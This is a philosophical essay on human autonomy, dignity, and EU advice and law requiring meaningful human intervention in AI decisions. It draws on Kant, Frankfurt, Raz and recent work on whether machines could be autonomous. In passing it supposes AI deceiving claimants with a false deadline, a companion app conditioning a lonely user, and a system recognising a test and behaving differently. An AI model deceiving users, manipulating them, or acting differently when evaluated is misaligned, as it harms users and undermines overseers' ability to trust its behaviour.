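# Human autonomy, human rights and meaningful human intervention in AI decisions

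## What is being claimed, and what do its terms mean?

Human autonomy is the power of people to govern their own lives. Since 2018, advisers to the European Union have made it a starting point for the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Their premise is that people are autonomous and machines are not. They conclude that AI systems should not improperly steer people, and that human beings must be able to intervene in the decisions those systems make about them. These conclusions affect ordinary life because banks, employers and public offices use AI to score loan applications, sort job candidates and pick out benefit claims for investigation.

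### The argument of 2018

The argument first appeared in the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). The group, known as the EGE, advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, on ethical questions that science and technology raise. It grew out of a body of biotechnology advisers that the Commission set up in 1991, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021), which renewed the group's mandate. The Commission's President appoints up to fifteen members, who serve in a personal capacity. All fifteen members then in office adopted the 2018 statement, with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven as rapporteur. The group is still active and released a statement on combining AI with data from the brain in September 2026, according to the notice *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI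 governance* (2026).

The 2018 statement binds no one. The EGE only gives advice, and a notice at the front of the document warns readers not to take its views for an official position of the Commission. The argument itself fills about a page. In steps, it runs:

1. Autonomy is the capacity of persons to legislate for themselves, that is, to form and choose the norms and goals they live by.
2. Only human beings have this capacity.
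3. Autonomy is an important aspect of human dignity.
4. Human dignity is the foundation of human rights.
5. Nobody may therefore manage people, or decide about them, in the way we manage and decide about objects or data.
6. So meaningful human intervention and participation must be possible in matters that concern human beings.

The EGE's own text puts the last two in the opposite order. The group derives the need for intervention directly from dignity, and then, with a "therefore", derives the ban on managing people as objects. Both versions contain the same requirements, but the order above gives a reason why dignity should call for intervention.

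The EGE's opening description is close to what philosophers call moral autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines this, in the strict sense that goes back to Immanuel Kant, as the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. The EGE uses a slightly wider sense, the capacity to set norms and goals for oneself and act on them for reasons one accepts. It also includes in its definition the right "to be free to set one's own standards". Having a capacity is different from having a right to exercise it, and the EGE gives no argument for inferring the right from the capacity.

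Personal autonomy is the condition of actually directing one's own life. A person can have more or less of it, and can have it in some parts of life but not others. The standard example is an addicted smoker who runs her own affairs well except when it comes to cigarettes. Philosophers also distinguish basic autonomy, a minimum status that most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. If every human being has the same dignity, it can hardly depend on how well each person manages their life, so the EGE needs to link dignity to a capacity that everyone shares. A deceptive chatbot mostly harms personal autonomy, since its victim keeps the capacity but loses some control over her life.

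Engineers use the same word for machines. Operational autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human direction, as a robot vacuum cleaner does to some degree. Recital 12, in the preamble to the EU's 2024 AI Act, describes it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", along with an ability to operate without human intervention. It comes in levels, and even a high level doesn't imply moral autonomy, since a system could run a warehouse for a year without help and never set itself a norm. By this definition, more operational autonomy means less human intervention. The EGE's conclusion therefore amounts to a limit on how much operational autonomy a machine may have where people are concerned.

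The EGE puts "autonomous" in inverted commas when it writes about machines, and calls the usage "somewhat of a misnomer". It argues only briefly that real autonomy belongs to human beings alone. Legislating for oneself typically involves self-awareness, self-consciousness and the authorship of one's own life according to reasons and values, and the group takes for granted that no artefact has these, however advanced. It then concludes that machines cannot have the moral standing of a person or inherit human dignity. This conclusion is secondary to the demand for intervention, which concerns what others owe to people and would not obviously fail if some machine turned out to be autonomous as well.

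Human dignity is the worth or standing that every human being has and that others must respect. Human rights are the rights people have simply because they are human, mainly against states. Many of them have legal force through treaties and, within the EU, through the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal value as the EU's founding treaties. Calling dignity the foundation of these rights means that the rights exist to protect a worth people had before any law. The EGE asserts this without arguing for it.

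The EGE's ban on managing people like objects applies "even if this is technically conceivable", so a more accurate system would not answer the objection. The group contrasts managing people with automating production, which it does not condemn. It adds that humans should determine which values technology serves and which final goals are worth pursuing, and that moral responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

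The EGE's conclusion about intervention is very broad. It covers matters that concern human beings "and their environment", which, read literally, includes traffic lights. The EGE also does not settle who should intervene. It could be the person affected by the decision, an official handling the case, or whoever operates the machine. The group has operators in mind in a separate list of principles, where it asks for transparent and predictable systems so that users can intervene in them or shut them down.

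The EGE also does not define "meaningful", though it discusses "meaningful human control", a related phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, which means that humans ultimately stay in control of a weapon and so are morally responsible for its use. For decisions about people, a workable definition of meaningful human intervention is an act by an informed person who has the power to change a particular decision and considers whether to do so. This definition excludes an official who signs whatever the screen shows.

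### The principle of 2019

On the day of the EGE's statement, the European Commission (2018) invited applications for a new expert group and announced that this group's guidelines on AI ethics would build on the EGE's text. A first draft in December 2018 drew more than 500 comments. The final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), followed on 8 April 2019.

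The High-Level Expert Group (HLEG) holds that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. It lists four ethical principles, in this order: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The HLEG writes that people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves", and that AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". Designers should instead aim to strengthen human skills and leave people a meaningful opportunity for choice. The HLEG says this requires human oversight of the work processes in AI systems.

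The guidelines contain no definitions of the six verbs. Working meanings, close to how philosophers and lawyers use the words, are these:

| Verb | Working meaning |
|---|---|
| Subordinate | Place someone under a power that can direct them and that they cannot effectively question or check |
| Coerce | Get someone to act by threatening to make their options worse than they are entitled to have |
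| Deceive | Cause someone to hold a false belief, in the strict sense on purpose |
| Manipulate | Influence someone by getting round or spoiling their reasoning (the exact definition is in dispute) |
| Condition | Shape someone's habits or preferences through repeated reward and penalty |
| Herd | Steer many people into the same choice so that their separate judgement stops counting |

The HLEG concedes, by writing "unjustifiably", that an AI system may sometimes do these things. An exercise app conditions a patient when it rewards her for each day of physiotherapy, and she may have installed it for that reason. A bank's program deceives a fraudster when it keeps him busy with invented account details. Few people would object to either. The qualifier fits "manipulate" less well, because many people think the word already implies wrongdoing. The HLEG gives no test for telling justified cases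 from unjustified ones, so a company accused of conditioning its users can admit it and argue that the conditioning is justified.

These guidelines are not binding either. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, states that they create no new legal obligations, though it endorses the HLEG's seven practical requirements. The first, "human agency and oversight", is that AI should support people's agency and not "decrease, limit or misguide human autonomy". Legislators later recalled the seven requirements in the preamble to the AI Act, again as non-binding principles, alongside the Act's binding rules. In the EU, people's legal rights to human intervention come from statutes, which cover a narrower set of decisions than the EGE had in mind.

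### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Human oversight is the standing arrangement by which people watch an AI system and can correct or stop it. The HLEG names three forms. A tax office that uses AI to select returns for audit could adopt any of them:

- **Human in the loop.** A person can intervene in every decision the system makes. An inspector looks at each selected return before the letter goes out.
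- **Human on the loop.** People can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it as it runs. Inspectors let the letters go out but follow the pattern of selections, and step in when it looks wrong.
- **Human in command.** People oversee the system's activity as a whole, its wider social and legal effects included, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. The head of the office withdraws it for small businesses.

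The HLEG does not rank a human in the loop above other forms of oversight, and holds that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. Its guidelines also include the rule that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The European Commission repeated this rule in its own document.

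Oversight in any of these forms is an arrangement, whereas intervention is something a person does in a particular case, so an organisation can have oversight without intervention. The head of the tax office may have full control of the system and never see a single return, which does little for a taxpayer whom the system has picked out by mistake. Only a human in the loop is sure to be in a position to act on each decision, and even then the inspector may approve everything without checking it.

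### Two separate demands

Both groups of advisers tend to make two demands together, though a system can meet either one and breach the other. The first is that AI should not improperly steer people. The six verbs express this demand, and the EGE had raised it a year earlier, when it warned of the manipulation of "choice architectures" (the ways designers lay out people's options) and mentioned a debate about a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". The second is that a person should be able to step in when AI decides about someone.

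Suppose a bank's program turns down an application for a small loan. The bank truthfully tells the applicant that a program made the decision, and on what grounds. Nobody has threatened or tricked her, and she can apply to another bank. The first bank has not steered her, but it has left no room for intervention, because no one there has the authority to reopen the case.

Suppose an insurer's AI system proposes a sum for each claim. An experienced adjuster reads every file and often changes the figure, so the human intervention is real. A chat assistant then gives claimants the offer and falsely tells them it expires at midnight. The insurer has met the demand for human intervention but still deceives its customers.

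The cases need different remedies. A human reviewer would help the loan applicant, but another adjuster would not fix the false deadline, because the deception happens in the conversation and not in the decision under review. Many systems steer people without making any decision about them that a reviewer could reopen. A video feed that trains its viewers to keep watching is one example.

The demands do overlap on one of the verbs, "subordinate". If the only lender available to an applicant, or a state agency she depends on, refuses her and nobody can reconsider the decision, she is subject to a power she cannot question. The lack of human intervention is itself a form of subordination, or close to it.

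The objection to manipulation follows more directly from autonomy than the demand for human intervention does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, self-rule requires that a person be able to govern herself and that her thinking and choices be independent of other people's manipulation. Manipulation can undermine that independence while leaving her entirely free to act, since freedom is about whether people can do what they want, and autonomy is about whether the wants are their own. But if a loan officer turns an applicant down instead of a program, somebody else has still decided, and the applicant governs her own life no more than she did before. Respect for her autonomy does not by itself explain why the decision-maker should be human. In the EGE's argument, dignity has to provide that explanation.

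## Why is autonomy tied to dignity, and do only human beings have it?

The EGE treats autonomy as an important aspect of human dignity without explaining the connection. The best-known explanation is in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which argues that a being able to give itself moral law has an irreplaceable worth, and that others may therefore never use it merely as a tool. But Kant's argument is about rational beings in general, so it is an awkward basis for the claim that only human beings are autonomous.

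### Kant's argument

Kant defines the will as a rational being's power to act on its idea of a law, whereas a falling stone obeys a law of nature without having any idea of it. People also act on personal rules, which Kant calls maxims. One of his examples is a man who needs money and borrows it with a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. Kant's test is whether someone could will that everybody act on the same maxim. The borrower's maxim fails because if everyone in need made false promises, no lender would believe them, and he couldn't get the loan.

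Kant argues that such a law can bind a person unconditionally only if her own will gives it. A law from outside, whether from a king or a god, could move her only through some interest of hers, such as a hope of reward or a fear of punishment, and would bind her only as long as she had that interest. Moral duty, as Kant understands it, doesn't depend on any such interest. A borrower's duty to be honest doesn't lapse when he stops fearing prison. Kant calls being governed by a law of one's own will autonomy, and being governed by anything else heteronomy.

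For Kant, the law people give themselves must hold for every rational being, so they can't simply make up their own rules. He also counts feelings, habits and inclinations as outside influences on the will, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains. A woman who becomes a vet because she loves animals therefore isn't exercising autonomy in this strict sense. This is a problem for the EGE, whose definition of autonomy includes the freedom to choose one's own goals in life. Guyer (2004), in *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, narrows the gap by reading human freedom as Kant's ultimate value. On this reading, the moral law preserves freedom so that all can pursue the ends they have freely chosen, as far as this leaves others equally free. The vet's choice would then deserve protection even though it isn't especially moral.

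Kant contrasts dignity with price, which something has if an equivalent could replace it. He says skill and hard work have a market price, and wit has a "fancy" price because people enjoy it, but keeping promises and being kind on principle have a worth that doesn't depend on their results. He reasons that things have worth only because the moral law assigns it to them, so the lawmaking that assigns all worth must have a worth beyond comparison. He concludes that autonomy is "the basis of the dignity of human and of every rational nature".

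This inference is probably the weakest part of the argument, because the source of a value need not have that value itself. An auction sets the price of every painting in the room, but that doesn't give the auction a worth beyond price. Kant would answer that auction prices depend on what bidders happen to want, and that if all worth depended on wants, there could be no unconditional duty. But this answer works only for someone who already believes in unconditional duties, and Kant admits at this point in the book that he hasn't yet proved there are any.

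Kant also has another argument, which assumes less. He says every rational being regards its own existence as an end and not as a tool, on grounds that hold equally for every other rational being. So I can't consistently claim this standing for myself and refuse it to you. An egoist may reply that he values his existence because it is his, which gives him no reason to value anyone else's. Kant calls his premise about shared grounds a postulate and promises to support it later. Still, the egoist would have to explain to other people why they should accept his standing and forgo their own, and it's hard to see how he could.

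From this Kant derives his rule that we must treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, never merely as a means but always also as an end. The word "merely" allows a passenger to use a bus driver as a means of getting to work, since the driver took the job for purposes of her own. The lying borrower breaks the rule because his lender can't possibly agree to a deception that works only while the lender doesn't know about it. So the rule counts directly against deceiving people, whether the deception comes from a person or a chatbot.

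Kant's rule also helps explain the EGE's complaint about managing people like objects. A warehouse can sensibly write off two boxes in a hundred if replacing them costs less than careful handling. A benefits office that knowingly refuses two valid claims in a hundred, because checking would cost more than it saved, is putting a price on the claimants. But a human official could adopt that policy as easily as a machine could. Kant's rule is about how others treat people, so it doesn't directly settle who or what should make the decision.

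### What makes a motive one's own

Most modern philosophers of autonomy leave the moral law out of their accounts. Since the 1970s they have mainly asked whether someone acts for reasons of her own, whatever those reasons are. It is hard to say what makes a motive her own, because every motive has causes outside her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports that philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction are the standard threats to autonomy, but do not agree on why.

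Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin began the current debate with the idea that people have desires about their desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want it is a second-order desire. Roughly, a person acts autonomously when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her.

Frankfurt's best-known example, from a 1971 essay, has three addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to stay clean to win, but he takes the drug anyway. He can truthfully say that he is moved by "a force other than his own", a phrase quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College. The willing addict is glad of his craving and, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains, would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have conflicting desires but has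 no preference about which one wins.

On a strict version of this view, the willing addict is autonomous and the unwilling one isn't, even though neither could have resisted the drug. Many people find that hard to accept. The view makes more sense for a parent who couldn't bring herself to abandon her children and wouldn't want to be able to.

The standard objection is that someone else may have planted the endorsement. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) retells a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is easy-going and thriving in her own way until the dean, who disapproves, has her hypnotised into a psychological twin of Ann. The two women now endorse the same desires, yet most people would call only Ann autonomous. The view also faces a regress, because if a desire becomes mine when I endorse it, something has to make the endorsement mine,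 and adding a third layer of desires only raises the same question again. Frankfurt answered that the series can stop at a commitment a person makes wholeheartedly, with no reason to go on deliberating. That may deal with the regress, but it doesn't explain why Beth seems to lack autonomy, since she is now wholehearted about her studies.

John Christman's solution is to consider how a person acquired her desires, so that one acquired through brainwashing doesn't count as hers. Other philosophers also require that she be able to respond to a wide enough range of reasons, or at least to revise her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires.

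Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), looks at a person's circumstances as well as her mind. To be the author of her life she needs three things:

- **Mental abilities.** She can form intentions, plan and carry the plans out.
- **Adequate options.** Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit who can decide only when to eat, sleep or scratch himself, and a woman on an island whom a wild animal hunts day and night. He has only trivial choices, and all of hers are about staying alive. Both may have excellent minds, and neither is living an autonomous life.
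- **Independence.** Nobody coerces or manipulates her. Raz thinks that coercion and manipulation put one person's will under another's, so he describes autonomy as partly a social ideal, a matter of proper relations between people.

Relational accounts give other people a larger role in autonomy. Early feminist writers distrusted autonomy because it seemed to glorify a "masculinist" ideal of the person (Stoljar 2024, *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*). Catriona Mackenzie and Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) kept the ideal but changed the account of how people acquire it. Other people help build the self-respect and self-trust a person needs to have her own point of view, and they can also prevent that point of view from developing. A woman whose family has always told her that her judgement is worthless may reason faultlessly from the premise that others know best, but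 on a relational account she is not yet governing herself when she does so.

### The deferential wife

These accounts lead to different conclusions about a case from Thomas Hill (1973). A wife devotes herself entirely to serving her husband. She wears what he likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex when he wants it. Suppose she has thought about her life and is glad of it.

Frankfurt and Dworkin would call a married woman autonomous if she is moved by desires she wants to be moved by, regardless of their origin. Christman would want to know how she came to have those desires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives a similar example of a woman who grew up believing that women ought to be subordinate to men. The example suggests that a person also needs to be able to examine her highest values critically. Raz's conditions concern whether the married woman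 has money, whether she could find work and leave, and whether anyone threatened or tricked her into the marriage. If she has real alternatives and nobody is coercing or manipulating her, his account leaves room to call her life autonomous.

On a relational view, a person who defers to others because she believes her own wishes don't count lacks the self-respect that self-government needs, however content she is. Some theorists go further and hold that the content of her desires is enough to settle whether she is autonomous. Bales, for example, holds that someone who checks what another person wants, and then wants that, hardly governs herself.

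Each verdict has a problem. If endorsement is enough, oppression no longer violates autonomy once its victims fully endorse their situation. If the content of a woman's wishes can disqualify them, outsiders can overrule her considered opinion of her own life, which is hard to reconcile with respecting her autonomy. An account that includes history and self-respect seems the least bad, partly because it doesn't depend on the observer's opinion of her marriage. The choice also matters for AI, because a companion app might, over some months, train a lonely user to prefer it to her friends and to be glad that she does. She would pass Frankfurt's test, so endorsement is a poor test by itself when a system can shape what people endorse.

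The wife has no less dignity than her husband, however we judge her case, and none of these accounts explains what that dignity is based on.

### Does dignity add anything?

Kant bases dignity on a capacity for morality, but there are other accounts, which Ulgen surveys in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*. For the Romans, *dignitas* distinguished people of high rank from everyone else. Christian theology bases dignity on the creation of human beings in the image of God, and Thomas Aquinas added that they have a rational nature. Hindu thought extends dignity to all living things, though its accounts of human dignity range from class-based ones to Gandhi's belief that all humans have it equally. In Confucian thought, dignity lies in conduct that shows benevolence, righteousness and integrity. Ulgen describes dignity in Islam as a status that God gives to the pious, though many Muslim thinkers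 read the Qur'an as honouring all the children of Adam. The African tradition of ubuntu links dignity to social honour and the capacity to form communal relations.

Some kinds of dignity can't support equal rights, because a person could lose them or never earn them. Jeremy Waldron's *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012) defends the idea of dignity as rank by suggesting that modern law gives everyone the high standing it once kept for nobles. Cleaners can now expect a hearing before anyone rules against them, as dukes once could. This account comes closer than Kant's to explaining why people should be able to contest decisions about them, though a hearing doesn't necessarily require a human judge.

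The basis chosen for dignity also affects how much dignity depends on autonomy. If people have dignity because God made them in his image, or because law and custom give them a rank, an autonomous machine wouldn't threaten their dignity. The EGE calls autonomy only "an important aspect" of dignity, which a Christian or a follower of Waldron could accept. Kant makes the much stronger claim that autonomy is the basis of dignity.

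The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept", that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either slogans or vague restatements of something more precise, mainly respect for persons and their autonomy. For instance, "death with dignity" often means that doctors respect a patient's wish to refuse treatment. If she is right, the EGE's argument is weaker, because it relies on dignity to provide a reason that respect for autonomy can't.

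One reply is that dignity and autonomy sometimes conflict, so they can't be the same thing. In the 1990s Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living by letting people throw him for sport in nightclubs. He wore protective clothing and wanted to continue. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a local ban on the ground of human dignity. The concept of dignity therefore has content, but a critic could well call it dangerous, because officials used it to take away a man's chosen job in the name of his own worth.

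A better reply is that people can be humiliated without having their choices overridden. Suppose that nurses leave a man with advanced dementia undressed in a corridor. They haven't overridden any choice of his, and he may not mind, yet they have plainly failed to treat him as he deserves. Ulgen's own example is the use of algorithms to predict grades, based on past performance and averaging, for students who couldn't sit their exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ulgen objects that this reduced individual students to statistics, which isn't mainly a complaint about interference with their choices.

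Macklin could answer that "respect for persons" already covers both cases, since her formula was never limited to autonomy. That seems fair, and it means part of the dispute is only about words. But replacing "dignity" with "respect" makes little difference to the EGE's position. With either term, someone still has to explain why a decision that no human being can reopen is disrespectful, and using the word "dignity" doesn't explain it.

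### Does only humanity qualify?

The EGE's brief argument doesn't establish that only human beings can have autonomy. The group says self-awareness and the other features on its list "typically" accompany autonomy, so autonomy may sometimes exist without them, and it gives no reason why a machine could never have them. Both sides of the recent debate largely accept that no artefact today has moral autonomy. The EGE makes the much stronger claim that no artefact could have it, "however advanced".

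If AI systems lack the autonomy that Kant ties to dignity, the reason can't be a lack of intelligence. They now prove major open conjectures and work for long stretches without help. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found serious flaws in all the major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, almost always after a single opening instruction. That is a high degree of operational autonomy, but Kant holds that skill has a market price rather than dignity.

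A dog has desires, and they can conflict, as when it wants a biscuit but doesn't want to come indoors for it. Frankfurt grants this but thinks the ability to form second-order desires is "peculiarly characteristic of humans", as quoted in the University of Arkansas' *What is Peculiarly Characteristic of Humans*. Robinson-Green disputes the significance of this ability, arguing that people learn more about their authentic selves from their steady dispositions than from moments of reflection, and that animals have steady dispositions too. Her argument is a decent case for crediting animals with a self, and perhaps with some personal autonomy. But it doesn't show that they have moral autonomy, which requires something like the ability to ask whether one's maxim could be a law for all.

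What, then, might an intelligent machine be missing? To the features on the EGE's list, other writers add accountability.

### Self-awareness

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make the most developed recent case that an artificial system could be autonomous without feeling anything. They start from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which defines a person as anyone with two "moral powers". One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them and acting from them. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Together, these powers come close to moral and personal autonomy.

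The hard part is "acting from", because Rawls wants citizens who are committed to justice, not ones who comply only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls needs this commitment to be reliable, so that citizens keep to fair terms even when they would gain by breaking them. Training could in principle give a machine that disposition without any feeling or inner life behind it. Researchers could test for it by simulating votes in which the system is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and checking whether it applies the same principles. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that a clever system might recognise the test and behave differently.

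As for having a good of one's own, they give the example of an artist who lives for her work and doesn't care about her own happiness. Her idea of a good life doesn't include pleasant experiences, but Rawls would still count it as a conception of the good. They therefore see no reason why a being without experiences couldn't have a similar one.

They also ask what sentience would add to a system that has both moral powers but no feelings. If personhood required sentience, an upgrade that gave the system the faint sentience of a shrimp, and changed nothing else, would turn it from a thing with the standing of a chair into a full member of society. That looks disproportionate. A critic could reply that personhood requires the moral powers and sentience together, so whichever came last would make the difference. But the example shifts the burden to the critic, who now has to explain what sentience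 adds.

Rawls's method limits this argument. He designed his idea of the person to avoid disputed claims about minds, so that citizens with different philosophies could share it, which means it can't settle those disputes. Someone who holds that understanding a moral law requires consciousness could still be right, even if her view doesn't belong in a constitution. The EGE was making an ethical claim about what autonomy is, so it could take her side, but it would need to argue for that position. The term "self-awareness" is also ambiguous here, since a system could keep track of itself as the one acting without having any conscious experience.

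### Reasons of one's own

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most current agents, cannot be morally responsible. In Keshet's view, moral responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments, and commitments require thoughts that mean something to the thinker. When a woman thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog for her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. Keshet argues that a language model's output likewise has meaning only because people interpret it.

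At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and a procedure picks one. The procedure may always pick the most likely token, or it may draw at random from the more likely ones, in which case the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that a random draw, though it can look like choosing, adds unpredictability but not authorship, because nothing in the process weighs the alternatives as reasons or endorses the result. In Keshet's view, models that write out their reasoning before answering are repeating the same process.

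List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, agrees that unpredictability isn't what matters but reaches a very different conclusion. List proposes three conditions for free will: the system acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. For example, a committee member's intention to vote yes makes the difference to her raising her arm if she wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and would have raised it with the intention in other similar circumstances. Whether a system meets the conditions depends on whether the best explanation of its behaviour has to treat it as an agent that chooses.

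Keshet's argument relies on the claim that probabilistic mappings from input to output fully describe what a model does. List would answer that firing neurons might fully describe a human brain at one level, yet people still have reasons for how they vote. A correct description of the mechanism doesn't rule out another in terms of beliefs and goals. Some evidence for describing language models in this second way comes from a 2023 study, cited by List, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the models had formed representations of space and time that stayed stable when the wording of the prompt changed.

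List's argument is stronger. Keshet also gives an incomplete account of training, in which models learn to predict the next token in existing text and sampling plays no part. But developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers or actions and training makes the ones that score well more likely. This weakens the idea that training gives a model nothing but statistics about human writing, though it doesn't show that the model's words mean anything to it.

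Still, List doesn't claim that any current system has free will, and treats moral responsibility as a further matter. An animal can meet List's three conditions while largely lacking moral thought. So List gives reasons to think that a machine could choose, but not that it could give itself law. Keshet's argument is about systems of one general design, so even if it succeeds completely, it can't show that no artefact could ever be autonomous.

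### Self-authorship

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a formal logic that applies Kant's universal-law test to an action together with its purpose and derives moral norms by proof. A machine that used it might well detect the false promise more reliably than most people. But running the test isn't enough for autonomy in Kant's sense, because the will must be the author of the law it is subject to, and here engineers have chosen the law and installed it. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) similarly distinguishes Kantian autonomy from the "functional autonomy" it recommends for language models, which is the ability to handle complex moral tasks without constant supervision.

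People don't create their values from nothing either. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that upbringing and education limit which ways of life a child will even find intelligible, yet nobody concludes that adults have no values of their own. They argue that what matters is the ability to revise what one was taught, perhaps with great effort, and that there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't do the same. By this standard, an installed moral test doesn't prevent a system from having its own values, as long as the system could come to examine the test and keep or reject it for reasons.

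But raising a child and manufacturing an AI may differ in purpose. Bales considers future AIs that matter morally but whose makers designed them to want only to serve. They are happy, nobody forces them, and they could leave whenever they liked. Bales argues that their autonomy would still be impaired because, like the deferential wife, they take their wants from other people, and they were made that way because it suits their makers. The wife at least has some wishes of her own. Bales suspects that a being could be autonomous if its maker had chosen its goals for its own good and left it plenty of room to decide how to pursue them, so the objection is not to outside causes as such.

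The historical and relational accounts that explain what is wrong with hypnotising Beth also count against a company's claim that its product is autonomous if developers have trained the product to want whatever its users want. They don't support the EGE's stronger claim, however, because the obstacle to autonomy is the developers' purpose. Developers could change that purpose, and nothing about being an artefact requires it.

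### Accountability

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) denies that AI systems can be moral agents because nothing reliably deters them. Engineers can make a system respond to penalties and then remove that response or delete its memory of them, whereas a clerk can't switch off the fear of dismissal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise keeps responsibility with the people and organisations that develop and use AI. Human beings who deliberately break rules can lose money or liberty and suffer for it. Technically preventing a system from breaking a norm doesn't mean that it understands the norm.

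These are good reasons not to let a company blame its software, but weaker reasons to deny autonomy. On Kant's view, someone who behaves well only because she fears punishment acts heteronomously. A being that no penalty could affect might still give itself law, as Kant supposed a perfectly independent rational being would. The ability to suffer a penalty matters for punishment, which is separate from self-legislation. Another sense of accountability, being able to answer for what one did and to take it back, is closer to autonomy. Keshet thinks that language models lack this too, because nothing in them owns their outputs.

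The claim that no existing artefact is autonomous in the moral sense holds up well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar themselves deny that today's AI agents have the two moral powers, doubt that a bare language model ever will, and expect that developers would have to build the powers in deliberately. Nobody has shown that developers couldn't do this. The EGE would have done better to limit its claim to existing artefacts and leave the future open.

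### A second autonomous being

The correction does little to weaken the EGE's argument, which rests on the premises that human beings have autonomy and dignity and that dignity gives them claims on how others treat them. Those premises are enough to establish the human claims. Adding that *only* human beings are autonomous rules out such claims for machines but doesn't affect the human ones. Similarly, a tenant with a right to a hearing before eviction doesn't lose it when a neighbour gains the same right. Kant's kingdom of ends, the ideal community in which rational beings live under laws they give themselves, has many members, and none of them loses dignity because the others have it.

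A second kind of autonomous being would not necessarily have the same rights as the first. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider extending human rights and duties to artificial persons, but reject this because humans and artificial persons would differ so much, for instance in what counts as the same individual and what each needs to go on existing. They tentatively prefer to accept that such systems would be persons and to rethink what each kind would owe the other.

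Whether only human beings have autonomy matters in two ways. First, if a machine had it too, its claims could conflict with human claims without cancelling them. Switching off a lending program to reopen a refused loan wrongs nobody today, but if the program were a person, its interests would also count and people would need to justify the interruption. Second, it affects whether meaningful intervention has to be human. Suppose dignity requires only that someone able to recognise a person as an end can reconsider her case. The reviewer must then be human as long as only human beings have that ability. If a machine ever had it, an artificial reviewer might give an applicant all the recognition she is owed, and the demand for a human reviewer would need a different argument, perhaps based on responsibility or on who should hold power over people.

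## Can autonomy ground human rights?

Human autonomy could be the basis of human rights whether or not machines ever have it. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the main treaties that followed it appeal to human dignity without explaining what dignity is. *Normative Agency and Cross-Cultural Human Rights in East Asia* (Corrigan and Cokelet, 2024) retells a story from the philosopher Jacques Maritain about a UNESCO meeting on human rights, where someone was surprised that people from such different cultures could agree on a list. Another participant answered that they did agree, but "on condition that no one asks us why".

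Grounding human rights means answering that question. In *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, Tasioulas distinguishes a ground, which is whatever makes something a human right, from evidence that it is one. Someone can have excellent evidence for a human right against slavery, since courts and treaties around the world recognise it, without knowing what makes it a right. A ground also helps settle how far a right extends. If people have a right to education because they need knowledge to run their own lives, the right covers learning to read but probably not a doctorate.

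### Griffin's two grounds

James Griffin's *On Human Rights* (2008) is the best-known attempt to ground human rights in agency. Griffin thought the term "human right" had become badly vague, with too few agreed criteria for when it is misused. Campaigners apply it to whatever they care about most, because calling something a right turns a request into a demand. He proposed treating human rights as protections of normative agency, the capacity to choose and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life. Anyone with some reliable ideas about what makes a life better or worse has such a conception, even without a life plan, and being cleverer than that threshold requires brings no extra rights.

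Griffin divides normative agency into three parts, each of which gives rise to a very general human right:

- **Autonomy.** People choose their own path through life, and nobody else dominates or controls them.
- **Minimum provision.** They have enough education, information and resources to make a real choice and act on it.
- **Liberty.** Others don't forcibly stop them from pursuing the life they have chosen.

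He distinguishes autonomy from liberty because different things threaten them. Indoctrination, manipulation and domination undermine autonomy, while compulsion and a lack of options restrict liberty. For example, a prisoner who has thought hard about how she wants to live has autonomy but not liberty.

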